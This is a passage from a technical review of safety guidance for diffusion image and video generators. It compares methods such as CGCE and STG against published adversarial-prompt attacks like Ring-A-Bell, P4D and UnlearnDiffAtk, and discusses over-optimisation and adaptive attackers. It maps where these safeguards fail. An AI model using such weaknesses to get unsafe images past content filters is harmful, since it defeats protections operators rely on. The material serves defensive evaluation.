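If $|\ell|$ never exceeds $C$, the averaged loss changes by at most $C\sqrt{2/(\pi\sigma_t^2)}$ per unit of distance between images, however jagged $\ell$ is. The loss is averaged over noisy copies of each image, and the copies of two nearby images have almost the same distribution. A tiny change to an image therefore can't move the average much, even if it is carefully chosen. Training on noisy images pushes a classifier towards this smoother behaviour.

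The guarantee weakens as the noise level $\sigma_t$ falls. The limit is about $0.8\,C$ per unit of distance at $\sigma_t=1$, $8\,C$ at $0.1$, and $80\,C$ at $0.01$. A guide trained on noisy images therefore has its strongest guarantee early in sampling and hardly any in the last steps, when fine texture appears. The proof also requires a bounded loss, so it does not cover the negative logarithm of a probability, which has no upper bound.

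The paper proposes two remedies for developers who want to keep an ordinary classifier. The first, random augmentation, runs the guide on several altered copies of the predicted clean sample, for example shifted, resized or recoloured, and averages the gradients. A texture that raises the score in only one exact position contributes little to the average. In a repeat of the bird test with ten alterations, the target's colour and shape began to appear in the ResNet-50's gradient. The second, the Polyak step size, adapts the length of each guidance step to the size of the gradient, which helps the sampler reach the requested condition in fewer steps.

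The paper added both remedies to FreeDoM, an existing guidance method, and generated faces to match a segmentation map (an outline of the facial regions), a sketch or a text, using 1,000 examples of each. Lower values are better in every column.

| Condition | Distance from request, FreeDoM | Distance, with remedies | FID, FreeDoM | FID, with remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation map | 1657.0 | 1575.7 | 38.65 | 33.31 |
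| Sketch | 34.21 | 30.41 | 52.18 | 41.26 |
| Text | 11.17 | 10.72 | 46.13 | 41.25 |

The distances fell by 4% to 11% and FID by 11% to 21%. One would expect both better realism and a closer match if the sampler made fewer meaningless changes. But the experiment tested the two remedies together, so it does not show how much of the gain came from augmentation.

In a separate test on ImageNet, Shen and colleagues used one version of CLIP to steer images with text and a larger version to score the results, to reduce the risk of rewarding adversarial images. The score rose from 25.9 with FreeDoM to 27.7 with their method. The two versions of CLIP may well share weaknesses, so the scoring is only partly independent of the steering. Shen and colleagues also say that adversarial gradients cannot be fully eliminated without training.

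### Steadying the gradient

Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, measured the problem more systematically. They trained two classifiers to recognise the label "female" in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, one on clean pictures and one on noisy ones. They call noise-trained classifiers "robust", but other papers use that word for adversarially trained classifiers, which are discussed below. As they added noise to test pictures, the clean-trained classifier's accuracy fell to chance before step 100 of 400.

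Applying that classifier to the predicted clean sample restored high accuracy. The authors then checked whether its gradients had recovered too, by comparing them at neighbouring noise levels:

$$S_g=\frac{\lVert g_t-g_{t-1}\rVert}{\lVert x_t-x_{t-1}\rVert}$$

Here $g_t$ is the classifier's gradient at the noisy image $x_t$, and a high $S_g$ means that the gradient changes abruptly from one step to the next. Using the predicted clean sample reduced $S_g$ substantially, but not to the level of the noise-trained classifier. So a classifier can label nearly every predicted clean sample correctly and still give unsteady gradients. This is a practical counterpart to the rippled classifiers of Sahu and colleagues.

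Their remedy is a moving average. The sampler does not use each gradient $g$ directly but keeps a running value,

$$\nu_{\text{new}}=0.99\,\nu_{\text{old}}+0.01\,g$$

and steers with that. Directions that persist over many steps accumulate, while those that keep reversing cancel out. The average starts at zero, which the authors chose deliberately so that unreliable gradients from the noisiest steps would have little effect. For a safety guide this has a drawback, because the broad composition of a picture also takes shape in those early steps.

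Without the predicted clean sample or any stabilisation, guidance by the clean-trained classifier broke sampling and produced no usable images. With both, it reached a class FID (the distance to real images of the target class only) of 13.9 on CelebA, better than the noise-trained guide. On an artificial set of sports-ball pictures, where the goal was to generate baseballs, the share of images that the classifier recognised as baseballs rose from 30% to 91%, and class FID fell from 155 to 18.5.

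The same classifier steered the generation and counted the baseballs, so the 91% would be weak evidence by itself. Class FID comes from a different network, and its large improvement makes it likely that the pictures did change. The evidence is weaker for CelebA-HQ, a set of larger portraits. The steering classifier assigned over 99% of 1,024 generated faces to the target class, and class FID fell by 7.5 points, but according to the paper, the male faces had changed only slightly, towards what the classifier treats as female features.

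A gradient can be steady without being correct. Averaging makes neighbouring gradients similar by construction, and if the guide's gradient points toward the same meaningless texture at every step, averaging won't remove it.

### Adversarially trained guides

Adversarial training deals with the guide's sensitivity directly. For each training image, the procedure searches for a small change that makes the classifier wrong, then trains the classifier to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, it looks for the classifier parameters $\phi$ that solve

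$$\min_\phi\;\mathbb E_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}-\log p_\phi(y\mid x+\delta)\Big]$$

where $y$ is the correct label, $\delta$ is the change and $\varepsilon$ limits its size. A classifier that relies on faint textures does badly in this training, because small changes can erase or imitate them. Earlier research had found a useful side effect: the gradients of such classifiers highlight features that people associate with the class.

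In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) applied this to guidance. They started from the problem that Sahu and colleagues later studied, that an accurate classifier can have useless gradients. An existing adversarially trained classifier was also unsuitable because a guide must handle noise. So they added noise to each ImageNet training picture, then searched for a change that would fool the classifier, stopping as soon as it made a mistake. They used the same classifier architecture and diffusion model as Dhariwal and Nichol. They ran each guide at its own best guidance scale and generated 50,000 images per condition.

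| Measure | No guide | Noise-trained guide | Adversarially trained guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones. Adversarial training made the images more realistic and less varied. It improved FID by only 0.12, compared with 2.94 from adding an ordinary guide.

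FID depends on a classifier's features, so the experiment also used human raters, who are the judges least likely to share a classifier's blind spots. They compared 200 pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same class label and initial noise, and judged which picture was more realistic and closer to its label. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the adversarially trained guide, 32.4% favoured the noise-trained one, and the rest saw no difference. Among raters who chose a side, a majority preferred the adversarially trained guide in 61.5% of pairs and the noise-trained one in 31.5%. This is good evidence of a modest improvement.

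Of the four guidance scales tried, the adversarially trained guide did best at 1, the value at which guidance agrees with Bayes' rule. Dhariwal and Nichol had found 0.5 best for their guide. The difference fits the idea that the adversarially trained guide's gradients are closer to those of a true probability, though a search over four values can't establish it.

Better gradients alone are not evidence that a guide resists hostile prompts. Adversarial training protects against small changes to familiar pictures. This experiment limited each change to a length of 0.5, while pure noise of the same dimensions has a length of about 222. A hostile prompt can produce pictures unlike anything in the guide's training data. If the guide misclassifies them, it will steer in the wrong direction even if its gradients are smooth.

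Kawar and colleagues and Vaeth and colleagues used class labels, and Shen and colleagues used ordinary texts, sketches and similar conditions, so none of their results measures resistance to attack. An experiment could measure this by running the same generator and hostile prompts with an ordinary safety guide and then with an adversarially trained one, and having an independent judge score the images. Smoother gradients should help most against attacks where the guide detects the unsafe content but its gradient changes the image imperceptibly.

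### Pushing the guide too far

Researchers who train image models to score well on a measure of quality call the general problem reward over-optimisation. *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it as a model exploiting loopholes in the reward function, the formula or network that supplies the score. Guidance doesn't change the generator's weights, but the sampler still searches for a high score each time it makes a picture. *RadAG* (2026) describes using a model of human preferences to guide the sampler through the predicted clean sample. The sampler could then exploit any loophole in the preference model.

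Over-optimisation would be clearest if a guide's score kept rising with the guidance scale while an independent judge's score fell. The experiments by Vaeth and colleagues come close to showing this. With the noise-trained guide on CelebA, class FID improved up to a scale of about 40 and then worsened, although the guide still consistently assigned the images to the target class. The other guides behaved similarly. Vaeth and colleagues attribute this to the conditioning overpowering the diffusion process at high scales, so that the samples no longer fit the underlying data.

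This is only a partial warning about safety. Class FID compares whole batches of images with real ones, and it can worsen because the images look distorted or too much alike. A safety guide that distorted images but kept them safe would only be less useful to the operator. The dangerous case is an image that looks right and still shows the forbidden content, which class FID is poorly suited to detect.

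*Explore or Converge?* (2026), which studies retraining models with a reward, shows two sets of images with similar reward scores, but one is varied and faithful to the prompts while the other is damaged in both meaning and diversity. Similar scores can therefore go with very different content. The damage from guidance need not be as severe, because guidance acts only over the steps of generating a single image, whereas retraining can build a way to exploit the reward into the model's weights over many updates.

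Stronger steering can improve results. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) reports that its guidance improved every metric over the same model with only classifier-free guidance, at every computing budget tested. The metrics include the rewards that the method targets, which would rise even if the guidance were exploiting a flaw in them, so improvement in any other metrics is better evidence. The metrics also measure general appeal, whereas safety guidance has to work against prompts that request the content it is meant to prevent. It is still unknown whether the safety guide's score would diverge from an independent judge's on such prompts.

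### One classifier as guide and judge

Na and colleagues use NudeNet both to steer generation and to judge the images in their nudity experiments, so a good result is ambiguous. They look for methods that score high on both defence success rate and prior preservation. An ideal safeguard would do this by removing the nudity and leaving everything else alone, but an adversarial gradient could also do it by changing NudeNet's score while hardly changing the picture. At one setting, text-embedding steering raised the defence success rate from 0.08 to 0.79 with a prior preservation of 0.90, which is consistent with either explanation.

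Na and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias and rescore the images with a different nudity classifier, from Falcons.ai. They report some mismatches between the two classifiers, but text-embedding steering still had a higher defence success rate than the other methods at comparable levels of prior preservation. If this advantage had come entirely from textures specific to NudeNet, it probably would not have shown up with a separately built classifier.

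The check supports the ranking of the methods more firmly than their success rates. A method can still rank above the others under a second nudity classifier even if both classifiers pass too many of its images. The two classifiers may also miss the same unusual images, and the study used no human judges to catch them.

The violence experiments used CLIP as the guide and GPT-4o as the judge, so a texture that affected only CLIP would not raise the share of images judged safe. With SDXL as the generator, GPT-4o judged 4% of the images safe without steering and 77% at the strongest setting tested, which is hard to explain unless the visible content changed. However, GPT-4o was asked whether an image might offend or distress a viewer, which is broader than violence, so it may also have counted images as unsafe for other reasons.

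Q16, an open-source classifier of inappropriate images, scored the same experiments as a check on GPT-4o. Across models and settings, the two judges' safety scores had a correlation of 0.943, so they largely agree on which configurations are safer. They may still differ on how safe each configuration is, because the correlation would be 1 even if one judge's rates were always 20 percentage points below the other's. Q16 is also built on CLIP, the model that does the steering here, so it is a less independent judge than GPT-4o.

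The gradient may exploit the guide more easily when it acts on the noisy image than when it acts on the prompt encoding. In the image, it can add any pattern that the denoising steps do not remove. If it changes only the encoding, the generator has to produce every change itself, which should make meaningless textures harder to create. Na and colleagues measured image quality on everyday captions with safeguards against nudity switched on. Steering the image worsened FID from 23.2 to 26.9, while steering the encoding improved it to 22.0. The score for how well images matched their captions fell from 31.96 to 29.97 when steering the image and to 31.14 when steering the encoding. These results fit the argument, but harmless captions give the safeguards little to correct, so the test shows only how much damage each method does in that situation.

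Their method also stops adjusting the encoding whenever the guide's estimate of unsafe content falls below a threshold. This is meant to save computing time, but it also limits over-optimisation, because the sampler stops optimising a score that is already good enough. If the guide wrongly passes an unsafe picture, the steering stops too early.

A more direct measurement would count the images that NudeNet passes but a second classifier flags, with and without steering. Any two classifiers normally disagree on some images, but if steering made this disagreement much more common, that would suggest it changes NudeNet's score more than the picture. People could then inspect those images.

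## Benchmark attacks on classifier-guided image and video generators

Two papers from late 2025 report how classifier-guided generators perform against published attacks. Both steer the text embedding, but their guides evaluate different things. In *CGCE*, which Viet Nguyen and Vishal Patel first published in November 2025, the guide evaluates only the prompt's encoding and finishes before generation begins. In Safe Text embedding Guidance (STG), by Na and colleagues, the guide scores the predicted clean sample during generation. A prompt that gets past one guide might therefore not get past the other.

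### Correcting the prompt before generation

CGCE stands for Classifier-Guided Concept Erasure. Its guide is a small neural network that learns from pairs of prompts. For each unwanted concept, language models write 1,000 pairs, each consisting of an unsafe prompt and a safe one that is otherwise almost identical. Because the two prompts differ in little else, the classifier has to learn what the concept itself does to the encoding. Training takes about seven minutes. When a user submits a prompt, the method works as follows:

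1. The text encoder turns the prompt into an array $e$, with one row of numbers per token. It also encodes a short list of words that name the unwanted concept.
2. The classifier compares each token of the prompt with the concept words. It gives every token an importance weight $s$ and outputs a probability $f(e)$ that the prompt contains the concept.
3. If the probability is 0.5 or lower, the generator receives the original encoding.
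4. If the probability is above 0.5, the method takes the gradient of $f$ with respect to the encoding, multiplies each token's part by its weight, and moves the encoding the opposite way:

$$g=s\odot\nabla_e f(e),\qquad e\leftarrow e-\eta\,\frac{\lVert e\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert}\,g$$

5. It scores the new encoding and repeats step 4 until the probability is no longer above 0.5 or the number of updates reaches a limit. One or two updates are usually enough.

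The generator then makes the image from the final encoding, with no further steering.

A confident classifier usually scores unsafe prompts very close to 1, where the logistic function is almost flat, so the gradient of $f$ is tiny. The update rule corrects for this by dividing by $\lVert g\rVert$, which keeps only the gradient's direction and gives every update length $\eta\lVert e\rVert$. For nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older open image model that most of this literature uses, $\eta$ is 1, so a single update is as long as the encoding. The direction has to be good, because an update in a bad direction would be just as long.

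Nguyen and Patel tested how much the steering direction matters by leaving out the importance weights. Attack success rose from 4.41% to 6.99% on P4D and from 27.46% to 40.14% on UnlearnDiffAtk. Both versions use the same classifier to decide which prompts to steer, so the difference must come from the steering.

### CGCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4

The main comparison covers nudity, as detected by NudeNet. SLD, a form of negative guidance, is listed at its mildest and strongest settings. SAFREE removes directions associated with unwanted words from the prompt encoding. The rows for prompt collections give attack success rates in per cent. The last two rows give quality scores on 30,000 everyday captions, where lower FID and higher CLIP scores are better.

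| | Unguided | SLD-Medium | SLD-Max | SAFREE | CGCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 36.41 | 26.64 | 15.68 | 12.35 | 4.62 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 97.19 | 97.54 | 64.21 | 74.74 | 3.87 |
| P4D | 75.74 | 70.96 | 40.81 | 48.90 | 4.41 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 63.60 | 52.30 | 35.60 | 44.70 | 1.90 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 97.18 | 52.11 | 21.83 | 80.99 | 27.46 |
| FID | 16.79 | 20.38 | 26.63 | 19.55 | 16.10 |
| CLIP score | 31.31 | 30.71 | 29.20 | 30.69 | 31.03 |

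CGCE's guide works from the prompt and NudeNet from the image, so this experiment avoids using one classifier as both guide and judge. GPT-4o mini, a vision-language model from OpenAI, also judged the images for every collection except UnlearnDiffAtk. It rated 2.10% of CGCE's images unsafe for Ring-A-Bell, 2.94% for P4D and 1.00% for MMA-Diffusion, all slightly lower than NudeNet's figures. The two judges' results differed much more for the baselines. For SLD-Max on P4D, NudeNet rated 40.81% of images unsafe and GPT-4o mini 18.75%. CGCE's low rates on these prompts therefore look reliable, while the baselines' rates depend more on which judge is used.

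UnlearnDiffAtk is the exception. The percentages are consistent with a set of 142 prompts, 39 of which still produced nudity under CGCE. With so few prompts, sampling error alone means the rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 35%. STEREO, which retrains the model to resist attacks, failed on 28.17%, one prompt more than CGCE. SLD-Max did better than both but considerably damaged ordinary images, with an FID of 26.63. CGCE therefore roughly matched the best retrained model in the comparison against this attack, and both failed on more than a quarter of the prompts.

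The choice of prompts matters just as much for other concepts. When Nguyen and Patel used CGCE to remove the style of Van Gogh, ordinary requests for the style succeeded 0% of the time, but prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 100% without CGCE. For pictures of churches, CGCE reduced UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 98% to 16%.

### Prompts that the detector misses

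Because of the threshold in step 3, CGCE does not steer at all when the detector misses a prompt. Ordinary classifier guidance fails more gradually. If the classifier rates an image 60% likely to be safe, guidance still pushes it somewhat, and can push harder later if the image gets worse. CGCE checks the prompt once and never checks the resulting image.

Nguyen and Patel tested the detector on more than 3,000 nudity prompts from P4D, Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion and Six-CD, a benchmark for concept removal. It recognised 99.22% of them using the encodings of CLIP-L/14, the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 99.71% using those of T5-XXL, an encoder in several newer models. This is encouraging because the detector was trained on 1,000 synthetic pairs, and Zheng and colleagues' work raised the concern that classifiers do badly on text unlike their training data. These prompts may be easy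 to detect, though. Ring-A-Bell's prompts express nudity strongly enough to produce it 97% of the time on the unguided model, and the detector checks the encoding for exactly this concept.

Attacks succeeded at least 1.90% of the time on each of these four collections, while the CLIP-based detector missed only 0.78% of the prompts. If both tests used the same prompts, the detector caught more than half of the successful ones, but steering still failed to prevent nudity.

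I2P and UnlearnDiffAtk have the two highest remaining attack success rates on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but neither was part of the detector test. The detector might miss their prompts, or the attacks might still work after it detects the prompts and their encoding is changed. A developer would need to improve the detector in the first case and the steering in the second.

Lowering the threshold would probably not help much with missed prompts. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.25 did not change UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate of 27.46%, and raising it to 0.75 increased the rate only to 28.87%. According to *CGCE*, this is because the classifier is so confident that it scores unsafe prompts close to 1 before steering and close to 0 afterwards. Such a classifier may well score missed prompts near 0 too, far below any practical threshold.

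The detector also wrongly flagged some of the 30,000 everyday captions: 7.18% with CLIP-L/14 and 11.32% with T5-XXL. For the 2,154 captions wrongly flagged on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the steered images stayed realistic (FID improved from 49.91 to 46.68) but matched their captions slightly less well (the CLIP score fell from 31.81 to 30.68).

Nguyen and Patel attribute the mild effect to very small gradients on harmless tokens. The update rule doesn't support this explanation, because it rescales every gradient to the same length. The importance weights may limit the damage more, by concentrating the change on a few tokens. The figures are also not quite consistent. If only the flagged captions had changed, the average CLIP score over all 30,000 should have fallen by about 0.08, but it fell by 0.28 in the main comparison.

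### How far to move the encoding

The step size $\eta$ acts as CGCE's guidance scale. Nguyen and Patel tried four values on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| Step size | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 19.65 | 13.68 | 3.87 | 0.00 |
| P4D | 20.22 | 11.03 | 4.41 | 1.10 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 10.70 | 5.50 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| FID | 16.78 | 16.61 | 16.10 | 16.96 |
| CLIP score | 31.30 | 31.23 | 31.03 | 30.64 |

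The number of images that NudeNet, which was not used for steering, flagged as unsafe fell with each increase in step size. If the larger steps had merely exploited flaws in the guide, this number should have stopped falling at some point, but it didn't within the range tested. This is some of the best available evidence that stronger steering by a safety guide can change what the images show. However, the CLIP score also fell as the steps got larger, and at a step size of 1.5, FID was slightly worse than for the unguided model.

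The main results are somewhat optimistic because Nguyen and Patel chose a step size of 1.0 after comparing results on these same attack collections. They also tuned the step size for each combination of concept and model, using values between 0.5 and 2.0 for nudity. An operator facing a new attack would have to choose it without seeing the attacker's prompts.

### Newer image models and video

CGCE can protect any generator conditioned on a text encoding, including models without a denoising loop. Two of the four newer image models tested, Switti-AR and Infinity-2B, predict an image at successively finer scales and do not start from noise. Each cell gives the attack success rate in per cent, first without protection and then with CGCE.

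| Model | I2P | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 31.90 → 9.98 | 69.85 → 7.72 | 83.86 → 2.81 | 25.20 → 0.40 |
| FLUX | 38.56 → 8.06 | 77.94 → 3.31 | 97.19 → 0.70 | 55.20 → 1.50 |
| Switti-AR | 17.72 → 4.40 | 51.84 → 9.56 | 92.98 → 9.12 | 28.90 → 3.60 |
| Infinity-2B | 35.23 → 5.80 | 72.06 → 4.32 | 95.44 → 4.91 | 54.80 → 2.26 |

I2P, whose prompts come from ordinary users, has the highest remaining nudity rate on three of the four models. On Stable Diffusion 3, about one I2P prompt in ten still produces nudity, compared with fewer than one in thirty from Ring-A-Bell. This is plausible for guidance based only on the prompt. An adversarial prompt's encoding may clearly contain the forbidden concept even when the wording is odd, whereas an ordinary prompt can lead to nudity without mentioning it, because of associations the generator learned in training.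 The result shows that adversarial prompt collections are not automatically harder than everyday use.

In a smaller test of the same weakness, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google, wrote 100 long prompts that suggest nudity without explicit words. These prompts succeeded on 31% of attempts with unguided Stable Diffusion 1.4, 57% with Stable Diffusion 3 and 78% with FLUX. CGCE reduced these rates to 0%, 6% and 8%. So the detector recognises many indirect requests, although nobody had adjusted the prompts in response to its decisions. The results for newer models leave out UnlearnDiffAtk, the attack that did best against CGCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

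For video, the tests used three generators and two prompt sets, called Gen and SafeSora-Sexual. The figures are the percentage of frames that NudeNet flagged:

| Video model | Gen | SafeSora-Sexual |
|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo | 59.87 → 6.53 | 21.27 → 4.82 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 28.10 → 3.67 | 23.00 → 1.48 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 36.43 → 3.02 | 22.70 → 0.86 |

The figures count frames, which makes it hard to estimate an operator's risk from them. If 3% of frames are unsafe, 3% of the videos might be unsafe throughout, or most videos might contain a brief unsafe moment. Neither prompt set is among the four adversarial attacks from the image tests, so these results show that CGCE works on video for direct or ordinary requests but provide little evidence about adversarial prompts.

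### Steering from the unfinished image

STG uses the image itself to decide when the prompt needs correcting. Its sampling loop starts in the usual way, with random noise and the encoding $c$ of the user's prompt, and then adds a check:

1. The network computes the predicted clean sample $\hat x_0$ from the current noisy image and the current encoding.
2. The guide scores $\hat x_0$. If its estimate of unsafe content is below a threshold, the encoding stays as it is.
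3. Otherwise, the method passes the gradient of the safety score $g$ back through the guide and the denoising network, and updates the encoding by $c\leftarrow c+\rho\,\nabla_c\,g(\hat x_0)$.
4. The sampler removes some noise using the updated encoding, which it keeps for the next step.

Changes to the encoding carry over from one step to the next, so small corrections can add up. The guide also checks repeatedly, so an image that looks harmless early on can still trigger steering later. Na and colleagues normally run the check only in the middle of sampling, for example from step 5 to step 45 out of 50. This leaves the first few steps, which strongly influence composition, unsteered.

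STG can catch an innocent-looking prompt that leads to an unsafe picture, which CGCE would miss if the prompt's encoding looked safe. But STG depends on its classifier recognising unsafe content in a blurred preview of the picture. Na and colleagues attribute part of their success on nudity to NudeNet, which they consider particularly effective against adversarial prompts, and they note that STG is less general where no suitable classifier exists.

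### STG's results on nudity and violence

The nudity test used 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows three STG settings, from fastest to slowest, with times for a batch of four images.

| Method | Defence success | Prior preservation | Time (seconds) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.08 | – | 15.8 | 8.2 |
| SLD | 0.76 | 0.65 | 22.7 | 13.5 |
| SAFREE | 0.36 | 0.73 | 23.2 | 13.6 |
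| STG, fastest | 0.79 | 0.90 | 23.9 | 45.4 |
| STG, intermediate | 0.88 | 0.84 | 30.4 | 45.4 |
| STG, slowest | 0.92 | 0.84 | 50.8 | 45.4 |

At the fastest setting, STG blocks about the same share of nudity as SLD, but its images stay much closer to what the unguided model would have made. Raising STG's defence success rate to 0.92 doubles the running time and moves the images further from the unguided model's output. The test used only 95 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly lie between about 0.85 and 0.96. It also used NudeNet both to guide generation and to score the images.

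Half-precision arithmetic reduces the three times to 14.0, 20.7 and 35.0 seconds, with nearly the same defence success rates. The unguided model's 15.8 seconds was measured at full precision, so it isn't directly comparable with these times. CGCE adds much less time. In Nguyen and Patel's measurements, it took 2.76 seconds per image, about the same as the retrained models, which need no extra computation during generation.

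Na and colleagues tested several generators on violence with 250 Ring-A-Bell prompts, using CLIP as the guide and GPT-4o as the judge. They varied the threshold at which steering begins. A lower threshold triggers steering more often.

| Generator | Unguided | Threshold 0.20 | Threshold 0.18 | Threshold 0.16 | Prior preservation at 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
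| SDXL | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| LCM | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Defence success rates rise with each column of the table, across generators with quite different designs. LCM makes an image in only four steps, so STG evidently doesn't need dozens of corrections. The rate for another model, PixArt-α, rose from 0.08 without guidance to 0.76 at a threshold of 0.18. On everyday captions, the strictest setting in the table worsened FID by less than 3% and lowered the CLIP score by less than one point.

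The protection is still weak on its own. At the strictest setting, GPT-4o judged between 20% and 32% of the images unsafe, and an attacker can try again. The drop in prior preservation also shows that stronger steering changes the pictures a great deal, especially for LCM. Some change is unavoidable when the original picture is violent, but a similarity measure can't distinguish necessary changes from needless ones.

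### Steering the image and adding a second defence

Safe Data Guidance uses the same guides as STG but applies their gradients to the noisy image. Na and colleagues report that it did well on violence, where both methods can respond to the image being generated. DUO, which retrains the model on pairs of safe and unsafe images, was the strongest baseline on nudity but was less effective on violence, which takes many forms that the training pairs may not all cover. Overall, STG gave the best combinations of defence success and prior preservation, and Safe Data Guidance did more damage to everyday images.

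The two guided methods were closer on artistic style. GPT-4o had to choose which of five artists had made a picture, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. It identified Van Gogh's style in all the unguided pictures and in 30% of those from each guided method. For Kelly McKernan, a contemporary artist, the share fell from 90% without guidance to 30% with Safe Data Guidance and 10% with STG. The test used only 20 prompts per artist, all ordinary, open requests for the artist's style.

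Na and colleagues also tested whether guidance helps a model that its developers have already retrained. They added STG and several other training-free methods to versions of DUO, then used concept inversion, a white-box attack that requires full access to the model and learns an artificial word whose encoding brings back the forbidden content. The test used 304 I2P prompts that were especially likely to produce harmful images. STG outperformed the other training-free methods under this attack and under ordinary Ring-A-Bell prompts.

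This result suggests that the two defences fail on partly different images, since steering stops some of the content that retraining let through. It is less informative about an attacker trying to beat both, because the artificial word bypasses the retrained model and the appendix describes no search that also took STG into account.

### Where the attack prompts came from

STG's black-box results all come from transferred attacks, whose prompts were not computed against STG. According to the appendix, Na and colleagues used prompts released with the Ring-A-Bell and SneakyPrompt attacks, including 200 nudity prompts from SneakyPrompt. Concept inversion attacks DUO directly, but it also appears to be a transferred attack with respect to the guidance.

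*CGCE* describes the kinds of access that attacks can use but doesn't state whether its own attacks used new prompts computed against the guided system. Its Ring-A-Bell percentages are consistent with a set of 285 prompts, three times the 95 that Na and colleagues used, so the prompts may come from several versions of the same released collection.

The distinction matters most for P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, because researchers can either rerun them for each defence or reuse old prompts. Most of the retrained models did far worse against UnlearnDiffAtk than against P4D. MACE, for example, allowed 66.20% of UnlearnDiffAtk attacks and 8.09% of P4D attacks. The researchers may have rerun UnlearnDiffAtk and reused P4D prompts, or they may have reused both sets of prompts, one of which was harder to block. SLD shows the opposite pattern at every strength, so the figures can't settle which they did.

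Even a fresh run of the attack would need a description of how it searched for prompts. The search might use only the generator, with CGCE switched on just for the final test, and would then get no feedback on which prompts the detector catches. A fully direct attack would include the detector and the encoding updates in the search. Without details of the search, CGCE's 27.46% can't be used to estimate what an informed attacker would achieve.

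### Why the baselines score differently

The two papers report very different results for SLD. Nguyen and Patel report attack success rates between 64.21% and 97.54% on Ring-A-Bell, depending on SLD's strength. Na and colleagues report a defence success rate of 0.76, which corresponds to an attack success rate of 24%. The attack success rates for SAFREE are closer, at 74.74% and 64% respectively. Without protection, they are 97.19% and 92%, so a general difference in prompt difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap for SLD.

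The description of unwanted content is a more likely cause. Na and colleagues gave SLD and SAFREE a long list of phrases about sexual content only. If Nguyen and Patel used a broader description covering many kinds of harm, SLD would have steered less directly away from nudity. SAFREE's results on Stable Diffusion 3 show how much this component can matter. Ring-A-Bell succeeded 58.10% of the time with SAFREE's negative text on and 76.79% with it off, compared with 83.86% against the unprotected model.

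The rules for counting nudity may also differ. Na and colleagues count an image as unsafe if NudeNet finds any of four kinds of exposed body part, while Nguyen and Patel specify a confidence threshold of 0.45. A longer list of body parts or a lower threshold would raise the attack success rate on the same images.

The version of the prompt collection matters too. SAFREE scored better in its own paper than in Na and colleagues' tests, and they attribute this to the official Ring-A-Bell prompts, which are harder than the version in SAFREE's paper. Comparisons between papers can therefore mislead even when the papers name the same attack, model and judge. CGCE allows 3.87% on Ring-A-Bell and STG allows at least 8%, but this does not show that CGCE beats STG, because the difference in set-up moved SLD's score by at least 40 percentage points.

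### What a fixed list of prompts can show

A fixed list of prompts is good for comparing methods and settings within one paper, because every method is tested on the same prompts. CGCE's large lead over SAFREE on Ring-A-Bell is therefore real for those prompts and that set-up.

A list of prompts can also be used to estimate how often similar prompts would succeed. At a step size of 1.5, none of the 285 Ring-A-Bell prompts succeeded against CGCE. If these were a random sample from a larger population, the success rate in that population would probably be below about 1%. But an attacker searches for the prompts that succeed instead of sampling at random, and the estimate doesn't measure how hard those prompts are to find.

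An attacker who already has the list of prompts can reuse them without extra work, so the measured rate is a minimum for that attacker. A rate of 4.41% on P4D corresponds to about 12 of 272 prompts. An attacker who knows which 12 work can submit only those and could succeed far more than 4.41% of the time, although some of the prompts might fail with a different random starting image.

*TEA* (2026), a paper on concept erasure, states in its review of earlier work that training-free methods, including steering at generation time, remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts. The high attack success rates for SLD and SAFREE support this. CGCE's low rates on most collections are a possible counterexample, but only for prompts that may never have been adjusted to get past its detector. Na and colleagues warn that attackers could target the external classifiers their own method relies on, and recommend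 restricting access to them. Testing that risk requires an attacker who can adapt to the guiding classifier.

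## Benchmark attacks on guidance by text description

Negative guidance takes its safety judgement from the image model itself. The operator supplies a text $S$ that describes unwanted content. The difference between the model's scores with $S$ as the prompt and with no prompt, $s(S)-s(\varnothing)$, then stands in for the gradient of an implicit classifier's log-probability, $\log p(S\mid x_t)$. The sampler moves against this gradient, which is not quite the same as moving towards safety. Let $q$ be the probability that the image does not fit $S$, and let $z$ be the raw number that the logistic function turns into $q$. An explicit classifier adds the gradient of $\log q$, while negative guidance subtracts the gradient of $\log(1-q)$:

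$$\nabla\log q=(1-q)\,\nabla z\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\nabla\log(1-q)=q\,\nabla z$$

For a harmless image with $q=0.99$, the factor multiplying $\nabla z$ is 0.01 under classifier guidance and 0.99 under negative guidance. Negative guidance therefore has no built-in tendency to leave harmless images alone, which is why Pan and colleagues object that it degrades images that needed no correction.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

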